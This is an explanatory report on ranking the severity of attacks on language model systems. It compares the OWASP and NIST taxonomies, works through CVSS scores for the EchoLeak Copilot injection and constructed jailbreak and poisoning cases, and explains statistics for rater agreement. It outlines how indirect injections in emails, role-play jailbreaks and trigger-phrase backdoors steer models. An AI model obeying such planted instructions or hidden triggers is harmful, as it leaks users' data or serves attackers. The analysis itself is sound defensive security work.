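# Ranking the severity of attack classes on language model systems

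## The attacks, and what a consistent ranking means

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text and produces text in response to its input. Companies build these models into chatbots, email assistants, search tools and agents (programs that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending messages or running code). An attacker may target any of these systems, for example by slipping instructions into a document the model will read, getting the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, or tampering with its training data. Security specialists group attacks that share a mechanism into classes and try to rank the classes by severity, because nobody has the staff or money to work on all of them at once.

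Several methods can rank attacks by severity. Scoring formulas turn the answers to a fixed set of questions about an attack into a number; the best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws. Attack trees are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. Expert elicitation collects and combines experts' estimates. A ranking from any of these methods deserves weight only if other people using the same method reach the same ranking and it matches what the attacks do to real systems.

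Organisations use severity rankings to set deadlines, payments and priorities. For years, US federal agencies set their deadlines for fixing software flaws by CVSS score. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that rule with a decision procedure that also takes into account whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains. Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually set the payment by severity. Security teams with a defence budget to divide need to rank whole classes of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, say the reason for ranking attacks is to let a team deal with the most dangerous ones first.

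Many of those teams start from the Top 10 list of risks for language model applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), which published the latest edition in August. Companies tie their controls, test suites and security questionnaires to the numbers on the list, so they have to update them when the order changes. For example, number six was Excessive Agency (a model with more tools or permissions than its task needs) in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption (uncontrolled use of costly computing) in 2026, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by Respan, a company that sells testing tools.

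A method for rating severity may serve one user well and fail another, because users need different answers. A government official deciding whether to restrict a model needs a yes or no about a single attack. In June 2026, for example, the United States placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. People running a bounty programme need a number for one attack, and people setting a budget need a ranking of attack classes.

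### Five classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the March 2025 edition is current. It describes attackers partly by what they control. An attacker with query access can send input to a model, as any user can. An attacker may also control something the model reads while it works, such as a web page (resource control), part of the material it learns from (training data control), or its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (model control).

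Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

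In direct injection, the attacker is the user and has query access. For example, a customer sends a shop's chatbot a message that overrides the shop's instructions and makes the chatbot disclose them. The victim is the shop. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party with resource control. For example, a stranger sends an email that tells the recipient's email assistant to forward private messages. The victim is usually the user, who did nothing unusual and may never see the email's text.

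A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user might obtain instructions for a weapon by presenting the request as role-play. The attacker needs only query access. The attack defeats the developer's restriction, but the person harmed is whomever the user turns the output against, who may have no connection with the system. Older work on computer security recognises three goals an attacker may have: to damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, misuse, for attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on what a system may produce.

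In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, the hidden flaw is called a backdoor. Developers collect training text from across the web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker might buy a domain on such a list and replace its pages. This attacker has training data control, acts long before anyone uses the model, and need not interact with the model afterwards. The victims are the developer and potentially everyone who relies on the model or on a product built with it.

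Model extraction recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters from its answers, or builds a working imitation of the model. For example, a customer might send a paid model many queries and train a copy on the replies. The attacker needs only query access, and the victim is the model's owner. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks, which knowledge of a model's inner workings makes possible. Its severity therefore depends on whether one counts only the copying or also the attacks that may follow.

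In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, someone who knows a person's details might query a model trained on a clinic's patient records to learn whether that person was a patient there. The attacker again needs query access, and the victim is the person the record describes. Membership inference can also be part of a larger attack. Researchers who recovered training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used it to identify which of the model's outputs were memorised.

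The harm may fall on a company, its customer, a patient or a stranger, and it may be a leaked email, a stolen product or a dangerous set of instructions. Any single severity ranking has to weigh these harms against one another, and two careful people can do that differently even if both understand the attacks.

### Where the taxonomies overlap

The definitions use different criteria. Prompt injection is defined by its mechanism, jailbreaking by its purpose, and data poisoning by the point at which the attacker gets in. One attack can fit more than one definition.

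According to Respan, OWASP's scheme treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct prompt injection in which the attacker wants the model to break its safety rules. Vassilev and colleagues instead treat both as subsets of a broader class, direct prompting attacks, which covers any attack by a system's main user through queries. In their scheme, direct prompt injection exploits the mixing of the user's instructions with more trusted ones, such as those of the application's designer, while jailbreaks are intended to get round restrictions on output.

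The two subsets overlap, since a user may override the designer's instructions to get a forbidden answer, but neither contains the other. A user who makes a chatbot recite its hidden instructions has carried out a prompt injection, even if the output is harmless. A user who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model that has no designer's instructions has carried out a jailbreak without a prompt injection.

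Mansour Bahar and Wazan treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as entirely separate, but their distinction conflicts with NIST's. They describe a jailbreak as an attack that overrides system-level restrictions, and prompt injection as one that typically inserts harmful instructions into regular input. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, describe overriding a developer's instructions to the model as prompt injection.

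Poisoning also overlaps with jailbreaking. An attacker can plant a backdoor phrase in training data that later unlocks any answer the model would otherwise refuse. Planting the phrase is poisoning, but typing it into the model later is a jailbreak. The two schemes also classify some other attacks differently.

| Attack | OWASP's 2026 list, as described by Respan | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
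| A user talks a model out of a refusal | Prompt Injection | Jailbreak |
| A stranger hides an instruction in an email | Prompt Injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| A stranger plants a false document in a database that the model searches | Data and Model Poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
| A customer copies a model through queries | Unbounded Consumption | Model extraction |
| An outsider tests whether a record was in the training data | No entry of its own | Membership inference |

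The full ranking, given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), has no separate entries for jailbreaks, model extraction or membership inference. It includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker, and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). Neither is an attack class in the sense used above.

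The definitions behind two rankings have to be matched before anyone measures how far the rankings agree. Suppose one analyst puts prompt injection first and another puts jailbreaks first. If the first analyst counts jailbreaks as injections, the two may agree about every attack they have looked at. Two analysts can also both put injection first but agree only on the word, because one has stolen emails in mind and the other has forbidden recipes.

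### Severity, risk and the step from instance to class

Severity is how bad an attack is if it succeeds and how easily someone can carry it out, regardless of how often it happens. These two criteria can favor different attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan call prompt injection a higher-priority threat because it is easy and works widely, and they note that backdoors may take more sophistication but can do significant long-term damage. Which is more severe depends on how much weight the person ranking them gives to ease and to damage.

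Risk is severity combined with how likely the attack is against a particular system. NIST similarly defines it by the extent to which an event threatens something and the severity of the outcome if it occurs. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends heavily on the application. A company whose assistant never reads outside documents runs almost no risk from indirect injection, however severe that class may be elsewhere. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same jailbreak technique has very different consequences against a customer service chatbot than against a model that can act on its own inside a company's production systems.

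Two security teams can therefore rank the same classes by risk in opposite orders and both be right, because they are protecting different systems. If they disagreed this way about severity, with the same assumptions about the target, at least one team would have made a mistake or be using the scale differently. Published lists do not always distinguish risk from severity. OWASP presents its entries as the most critical security risks to language model applications in general, and a general list cannot reflect what a particular reader has deployed.

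CVSS and similar formulas apply to instances, each of which is a single attack on a single system. An attack class is a group of attacks, so ranking classes requires a rule for combining the scores of many instances into one figure, and the choice of rule can decide the ranking.

The ranking of two attack classes can depend on how their scores are summarized, even when everyone agrees on the score of each attack. For example, if one class has three instances scored 9, 3 and 3, and another has three scored 6, 6 and 6, the first class ranks higher by highest score (9 to 6). The second ranks higher by mean (6 to 5) and by median, the middle score (6 to 3).

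Neither rule is right for all purposes. A hospital or a power company that could not survive one catastrophe has reason to use the maximum. A mean is more useful to a team that expects a steady stream of attacks and wants to estimate the total damage, but a plain mean counts each instance once, as if attackers used them all equally often. If a share p of the attacks in the first class are of the severe kind, the expected score is 9p + 3(1 − p), which exceeds 6 when p is above one half. The first class then returns to the top, but the score now includes frequency, which moves it from a measure of severity towards a measure of risk.

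The results of both rules also depend on which instances researchers happened to collect. The maximum can only rise as the collection grows, so a class that many researchers study has more chances to include an extreme case. The mean can change with each addition, so one more instance at 9 would raise the first class to 6, level with the second. A class ranking is hard to check, and harder to reproduce, without the rule used to combine scores and the method used to choose instances.

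### Reliability, validity and the measurement of agreement

A rater is a person or a model that assigns scores or ranks. Reliability is how closely scores agree between raters, or for one rater at different times. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. Ten analysts who have read the same alarming article about data poisoning may all rank poisoning first, even if the article is wrong. Their ranking would be highly reliable but no more valid than the article.

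Practitioners voting on OWASP's list put prompt injection first for the third edition running, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if practitioners overrated injection. Agreement among the voters can't show which explanation is right. That would take evidence from outside the vote on how often attacks fail and what resources the defences require.

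Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect, because raters who give incompatible orders under the same definitions and assumptions cannot all be right. Low reliability therefore limits how valid a typical rater's ranking can be, which is a good reason to measure reliability first. Researchers have several statistics for this.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance when one answer is very common. For example, if two raters sort 100 attacks into "severe" and "not severe", and each calls 90 of them severe, they might agree on 82. If they had assigned those labels at random, their expected agreement would also be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

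Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two raters above, kappa is 0. If they had agreed on 94 attacks, it would have been 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance. It suits yes-or-no questions and choices among a few categories. Basic kappa works poorly on a 0 to 10 scale because it treats scores of 9 and 8 as the same level of disagreement as scores of 9 and 0. Weighted versions of kappa reduce this problem.

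Finn's coefficient takes account of distance. It compares how widely the raters' scores for the same attack spread with how widely they would spread if the raters picked points on the scale at random, every point being equally likely:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (observed variance within attacks / variance expected from random scoring)

On a scale with k equally spaced points, the random variance is (k² − 1) / 12. Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 make 11 points, so the random variance is 120 / 12, or 10. If three raters give an attack 6, 7 and 8, the variance of their scores is 1 and the coefficient is 0.9. The measure's weakness is that it assumes random scores would be spread evenly across the scale. Raters who rarely score outside the upper half will therefore look consistent even if they cannot tell one attack from another.

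Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, uses only the order in which raters rank the classes. It runs from 0, where every class has the same average rank, to 1, where all the raters give the same order. Suppose three raters rank three classes, with 1 for the most severe.

| Class | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
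| Data poisoning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If the raters had no common view, the rank sums would tend to bunch around their average, here 6. If they agreed fully, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9. W measures how far the actual sums have moved towards that second pattern. The squared distances from the average are 4, 0 and 4, and their total, S, is 8. With m raters and n classes,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = (12 × 8) / (9 × 24) = 0.44.

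With only three raters, a W of 0.44 is weak evidence both of moderate agreement and for the combined order (injection, jailbreak, poisoning). Raters who ranked the three classes at random would reach a W of 0.44 or more in 13 cases out of 36, or 36% of the time, and would agree unanimously in one case out of 36. With thirty raters, a W of 0.44 would almost never arise by chance, so W is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the panel.

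The measured agreement also depends on the statistic. When the three raters are compared in pairs, class by class, they give exactly the same rank in only 2 of 9 comparisons (22%). Random ranking would give 33%, and kappa is slightly below zero. W is higher because it counts near misses as partial agreement, and the near misses here are mostly in the same direction.

The gap between a measure of scores and a measure of order can be even wider. Suppose three raters score three attacks from 0 to 10. The first attack gets 6, 7 and 8, the second 7, 8 and 6, and the third 8, 6 and 7. Scores for the same attack differ by at most two points, and Finn's coefficient is 0.9. Yet every attack averages 7, each rater ranks a different attack first, and W is exactly 0. A bounty programme that pays by score could use these ratings, but a security team could not use them to decide which attack to deal with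 first.

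## What the CVSS formula does with attacks on language models

CVSS calculates a score from eight questions about a flaw, each with two to four permitted answers. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the questions, the formula and every weight in it. Two raters who give the same answers therefore reach the same score, and when their scores differ, anyone can find which answers caused the difference. For attacks on language models, one or two debatable answers can move the score by more than two points, which is enough to change how attack classes rank.

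### The eight metrics and the formula

CVSS calls each question a metric. The eight base metrics of version 3.1 cover features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across customers. The weights below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
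| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed; the answer selects the formula |
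| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the system stops working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The three kinds of loss at the bottom of the table combine into an impact sub-score (ISS), and the first four metrics multiply into a measure of how easy the attack is:

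ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Score = Impact + Exploitability

If Scope is Changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The formula caps the score at 10, then rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0 no matter how easy the attack is. The fifteenth-power term has almost no effect unless the losses are close to total.

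FIRST labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. It requires anyone who publishes a score to include the answers that produced it, written as a line of abbreviations called a vector. For example, AV:N/AC:L stands for a network attack of low complexity.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Its CVE number, the public identifier for one known vulnerability in one product, is CVE-2025-32711. The attacker emails instructions to an employee, and Copilot may follow them if it retrieves that email while answering a question. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw, Copilot could then send the attacker chat histories and stored documents. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

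Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 (High). The record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes both vectors. In both, the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges or user interaction, causes a High loss of confidentiality and does not affect availability. Microsoft rated Scope as Changed and the loss of integrity as Low, while NVD rated Scope as Unchanged and the loss of integrity as None.

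Microsoft's answers produce its score as follows:

ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657

Impact = 4.717

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

With NVD's answers, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. Adding the same exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Both published scores therefore follow from the formula, and the 1.8-point gap comes entirely from the different answers for Scope and Integrity.

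| Scope | User Interaction | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | None | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |
| Changed | None | None | 8.6 |
| Unchanged | None | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | Required | Low | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | None | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Required | Low | 7.1 |

Raters can reasonably answer Scope either way. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application or an operating system, that controls who can use which resources. The flaw is in Copilot, but the leaked documents are in mail and file services. A rater who thinks those services have their own access controls will answer Changed. Another might answer Unchanged because one set of Microsoft 365 permissions governs both the assistant and the documents.

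FIRST's guidance gives some support to NVD's Integrity rating. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* has an example in which a stranger sends a web server a request and gets back the administrator's password. The stranger might use the password to do further damage, but FIRST tells raters to count only the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, so it scores the leak alone. The resulting vector is the same as NVD's for EchoLeak. Microsoft's rating of Low could still be right if the rater counts the attacker's influence over what Copilot writes as a limited modification of data.

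Microsoft and NVD both answered None for User Interaction, and EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack because the employee need not open the email or follow a link. But a post that Intruder collected says the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. FIRST's definition of Required covers any flaw that an attacker can exploit only after a user takes some action, and it mentions processes that a user starts. Asking Copilot a question arguably qualifies. Changing only this answer to Required in Microsoft's vector lowers the score to 8.2, and changing Scope as well lowers it to 7.1. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters disagree on metrics including Scope and User Interaction.

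A second Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53774, shows a smaller version of the same problem. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 6.5 in *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), while the security research company STAR Labs scores it 7.5 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025). The STAR Labs page contains inputs for both scores, though a reader who sees only the number can't tell. Its vector has a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, which gives 7.5, but the breakdown beneath has a Low loss of both, which gives 6.5.

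### A jailbreak and a poisoning attack on the same scale

The next two attacks are constructed examples, with answers chosen to show how the formula treats attacks unlike EchoLeak.

A user who jailbreaks a public chatbot to obtain forbidden instructions sees nobody else's data, changes no files and leaves the service running normally. The attack works over the network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or participation by another person. Its Scope is Unchanged. The score is 0.0 if the rater decides that harmful text is not a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and 5.3 if the rater treats it as a Low loss of integrity because the model has produced something its owner meant to prevent.

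Under the formula, an attack with no impact scores 0, but any impact adds the full exploitability score. Changing only the rating of the harm therefore cannot produce a score between 0 and 5.3. Of the 5.3 points, 3.9 come from how easy the attack is and only 1.4 from the damage. The largest jump in the score thus depends on the hardest question to answer about a jailbreak, which is whether forbidden text counts as damage to the system at all. Raters who agree that it does can still disagree about other metrics. One who treats the user's chatbot account as a Low privilege would get 4.3 instead of 5.3.

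In the second example, an attacker plants a backdoor through web pages that a developer later collects, and the model gives false answers whenever the trigger phrase appears. The rater records a High loss of integrity and no other loss, and rates the attack as a network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction, with Scope Unchanged. The score is 7.5 if Attack Complexity is Low and 5.9 if it is High.

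FIRST's definitions allow raters to score the attack complexity of data poisoning as either High or Low. Complexity is High when an attacker cannot succeed at will and has to put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. A poisoner has to wait for the developer to collect the poisoned pages and hope that they survive filtering, which points to High. But FIRST also tells raters to assume that the attacker knows the target's configuration and default defences well. An attacker who knows which pages the developer collects and what its filters miss might expect the attack to work every time, which points to Low.

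| Attack | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (EchoLeak) | Scope Changed, User Interaction None | 9.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection (EchoLeak) | Scope Unchanged, User Interaction Required | 7.1 |
| Data poisoning (constructed) | Attack Complexity Low | 7.5 |
| Data poisoning (constructed) | Attack Complexity High | 5.9 |
| Jailbreak (constructed) | Harmful text is a Low loss of integrity | 5.3 |
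| Jailbreak (constructed) | Harmful text is not a loss | 0.0 |

With Microsoft's answers, injection ranks above poisoning whether the poisoning attack is rated low or high in complexity. Pairing the four combinations of Scope and User Interaction for injection with the two complexity levels for poisoning gives eight comparisons, and injection ranks higher in seven of them. Poisoning ranks higher only when it scores 7.5 and injection scores 7.1.

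The reversal also depends on the rater treating User Interaction differently in the two cases. Someone who counts an employee's question to Copilot as participation might also count the developer's decision to train a model. Poisoning would then score 6.5, and injection would rank first again. A rater could defend the difference because the developer's collection software runs automatically and the attacker can type the trigger phrase, but another rater could reasonably disagree.

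A different reading of Scope reverses the order without this difficulty. A rater who agrees with NVD that Copilot and the documents it reads are under one authority would score EchoLeak at 7.5. The same rater might reasonably rate Scope as Changed for a poisoned model whose false answers spread into products other companies have built on it. With low complexity, poisoning then scores 8.6. The two ratings are consistent because EchoLeak involves one company's services, while the poisoning affects several companies' products.

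The jailbreak ranks last in every combination in the table, but this is weak evidence that jailbreaks matter least. The base metrics do not count harm to people outside the system, which is most of the harm a jailbreak does.

### Objections to the formula

Some of the formula's best-known critics have helped maintain CVSS. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) object in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that the formula's weights lack a published justification. FIRST lists two of the five authors, Art Manion and Deana Shick, as contributors to version 3.1. Manion had already criticised the system in his slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

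One of the oldest complaints is that the formula does arithmetic on ordered categories. The Attack Vector categories are ordered, since an attack from anywhere on the internet is worse than one that requires touching the machine. But nothing in the definitions implies that Network is 0.85 and Adjacent 0.62, or that the gap between them is three times as large as the one between Adjacent and Local. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a post on a security mailing list, compares the system to faulty software that compresses complex descriptions into a single number.

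The weights in the CVSS formula can decide which of two attacks ranks higher. Suppose one attack causes a High loss of confidentiality but requires a user to take part, while another causes Low losses of confidentiality and integrity with no user involved. Both have low complexity, work over the network and need no privileges, and Scope is Unchanged. They score 6.43 and 6.40 before rounding, and both round up to 6.5. If the weight for a Low loss were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second attack would score 6.7 and rank first, but at 0.20 it would score 6.2 and rank second. All three weights preserve the order of None, Low and High, so that order alone does not determine which attack is worse. Ranking attack classes by their mean score carries the same uncertainty, because a mean depends on the distances between scores.

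FIRST explains in outline where the weights came from. The group that maintains CVSS gave metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical severity. The consulting firm Deloitte & Touche then helped the group adjust the formula until the scores fitted these categories. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point. In FIRST's example, a combination of metric values that should be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3, which is in the Critical range. The specification does not include the vulnerabilities or ratings the group used, so readers cannot repeat the fitting.

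Later measurements show that the formula fits expert opinion better than this tolerance suggests. NIST's draft report *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with the closest set of scores that agreed completely with recorded expert judgements. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The report put the acceptable deviation at 0.20 points, less than half the figure in the specification. Mell, Spring and colleagues published the final version as *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*.

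The formula's close agreement with the experts' judgements is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the scores are valid, because the experts were people who maintain CVSS, and at least six of the final report's co-authors are also on FIRST's list of contributors to version 3.1. The agreement shows that the formula matches their views, but they could be wrong about how much harm attacks do. The formula is also older than the attacks considered here. Version 3.0 became an international standard in March 2016, before companies were selling assistants built on large language models, and version 3.1 made no major changes to the formulas.

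CVSS does not measure harm to people outside the system. Its impact metrics cover information, data and the working of a service. FIRST lists threats to life or property as outside the scope of CVSS, along with the number of customers affected and the money lost. This omission has a limited effect on the ranking of most software flaws, because an attacker usually has to steal data or disable something before anyone gets hurt, and the score reflects that step. A jailbreak can lead to harm without that step, so one that gets weapon instructions from a chatbot can score the same on all eight metrics as one that gets a rude poem.

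The metrics also barely account for attacks that work only some of the time. A conventional exploit often works every time against a vulnerable version of a program, whereas the same text sent twice to a language model may succeed once and fail once. Version 3.1 can record this only under Attack Complexity, where Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success. FIRST gives repeated attempts to exploit a brief timing error as an example of High. But an attack that works nine times in ten and one that works once in a hundred could both be rated High and lose the same number of points.

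A low success rate reduces the danger less when the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, someone with a jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95). Making 300 attempts might take little effort against a chatbot that allows unlimited questions, and the user may want only one harmful answer. An attacker who sends 300 emails to one employee is much more likely to attract attention. No base metric measures how often an attack succeeds or how many attempts the attacker gets.

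### FIRST's reply

FIRST's main defence is that critics and users expect the base score to do something it was not designed to do. In the version 3.1 user guide, FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case for an attack on any customer, and customers are supposed to adjust it for their own circumstances and current threats. NIST gives the same warning in *Vulnerability Metrics*, its guide to NVD's scores.

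CVSS has two optional groups of metrics for adjusting a base score. The Temporal metrics reduce the score when, for example, no working attack code exists or an official fix is available. Microsoft's Temporal values for EchoLeak lower its score from 9.3 to 8.1. The Environmental metrics let a customer change any base value to suit its own systems and give more weight to the kind of loss that matters most to it.

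The two Copilot flaws show why it is useful to distinguish severity from likelihood. Both have a severity score of 7.5, EchoLeak's from NVD and the other flaw's from STAR Labs. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a separate model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, gave EchoLeak 7.2% in November 2026 and the other flaw 0.6% in July, a twelvefold difference.

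In practice, many organisations use the base score on its own. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that too many organisations treat it as a measure of their own risk. Some rules encourage this habit. According to FIRST's guide, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their computing systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. The constructed jailbreak is below that threshold on one reading (0.0) and above it on the other (5.3).

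FIRST is right that a severity score should not have to predict how often attacks happen, but its reply answers only part of the criticism. Severity as defined earlier includes how bad an attack is and how easily someone can carry it out, so it covers both the physical harm that follows from a successful jailbreak and the share of attempts that succeed. The distinction between severity and risk also does not answer the criticism of the arithmetic, because a score for severity alone still needs a reason for its weights.

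### Version 4.0

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3.1 is still in use. Both scores for EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, use version 3.1. Version 4.0 removes several of the difficulties described above and moves others to a different question.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, has no Scope metric. Raters record losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any later systems affected. This is clearer than Scope, where a single answer changed the whole formula. For EchoLeak, a rater could record the leak of documents separately from any damage to Copilot itself. But the rater still has to decide which components count as part of Copilot. FIRST treats a component as part of the vulnerable system if it serves only that system, such as a database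 used by a single smart speaker. Mail and file storage serve people directly as well as through Copilot, which suggests that they are later systems. A rater who regards Microsoft 365 as one product could disagree.

In CVSS 4.0, User Interaction has three possible values. None means that nobody but the attacker has to do anything. Passive covers limited, involuntary participation, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active requires a deliberate step, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. Passive suits EchoLeak better than either value in version 3.1, because the employee does something ordinary without knowing that it sets off an attack. The choice between None and Passive can still change the score considerably, because a network attack that needs no privileges is in the most severe of the three groups for ease of access only if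 the value is None.

Under the new version, accounts that attackers can create for themselves, including free trials, generally do not count as a privilege. A jailbreak by someone who signs up for a public chatbot would therefore normally be rated None for Privileges Required, and the dispute between 5.3 and 4.3 in the example above would not arise.

FIRST has also replaced the formula. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of answers, far too many for experts to rank one by one, so FIRST sorted them into 270 sets of similar severity. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts then compared the sets, and Elo, the algorithm used to rate chess players, turned their choices into a ranking. A set receives more points if it wins more comparisons or beats higher-rated sets. If the points follow the usual chess scale, a 100-point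 lead means that an expert should judge the higher set more severe about 64% of the time.

Next, FIRST had to divide this order into Low, Medium and the higher categories. Five members of a group of more than thirty marked the boundaries, and FIRST averaged their choices. It then fitted the sets into the scores available within each category. The results are in a lookup table, and small deductions separate combinations within the same set.

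This largely answers the complaint about multiplying categories. The order of the sets comes from experts' direct comparisons, so it doesn't depend on assuming that Network is worth 0.85. The deductions still involve some arithmetic, because they count the steps between answers and average the results. More importantly, the points measure how consistently experts judge one set to be worse than another, not how much more damage it does. If nearly all experts agreed that one attack was slightly worse than another, the gap in points would be large.

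The sets also give some different attacks the same score. If all the other answers are the same, an injection that causes only a High loss of confidentiality ties with a poisoning attack that causes only a High loss of integrity, because both combinations fall into the same set, at the same distance from the top of it. They also tie in version 3.1, at 7.5. A company that cares much more about leaked email than about false answers has to use the Environmental metrics to score them differently.

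Version 4.0 no longer counts the number of attempts in Attack Complexity, but it adds a metric called Attack Requirements that can cover attacks that sometimes fail. Raters set it to Present when success depends on conditions in the target that the attacker does not fully control, and FIRST notes that such an attack may need several launches. A rater could therefore choose Present for an injection that works on some attempts. But the metric allows only a yes-or-no answer, and the scoring table puts every attack with either High complexity or Present requirements into the same broad group. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still get the same score as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

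The new Safety metric is the closest FIRST comes to counting harm to people. It applies when an attack could predictably cause major physical injury to at least one person. A supplier can mark Safety as Present in the supplementary information, but this doesn't affect the score. A customer can also add it to the Environmental metrics, where it raises the customer's own score. Safety is never part of the base score, which is usually the only score that suppliers and databases publish.

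A poisoned model that controls factory machinery could meet the definition of Safety, but a jailbroken chatbot probably could not, because any injury would depend on what the user later did with its answer. FIRST also reserves the customer's Safety value for flaws that affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, so a rater who sees no such loss in a jailbreak cannot apply it. The person at risk may be neither the supplier nor the customer, and so may have no say in either score. Schemes written for AI systems, such as AIVSS, add metrics meant to fill such gaps. In CVSS 4.0 itself, the rater still has to decide whether forbidden text is a loss of integrity. If it is not, and nothing else is lost, the jailbreak scores 0.

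## Experiments on whether people agree when they score

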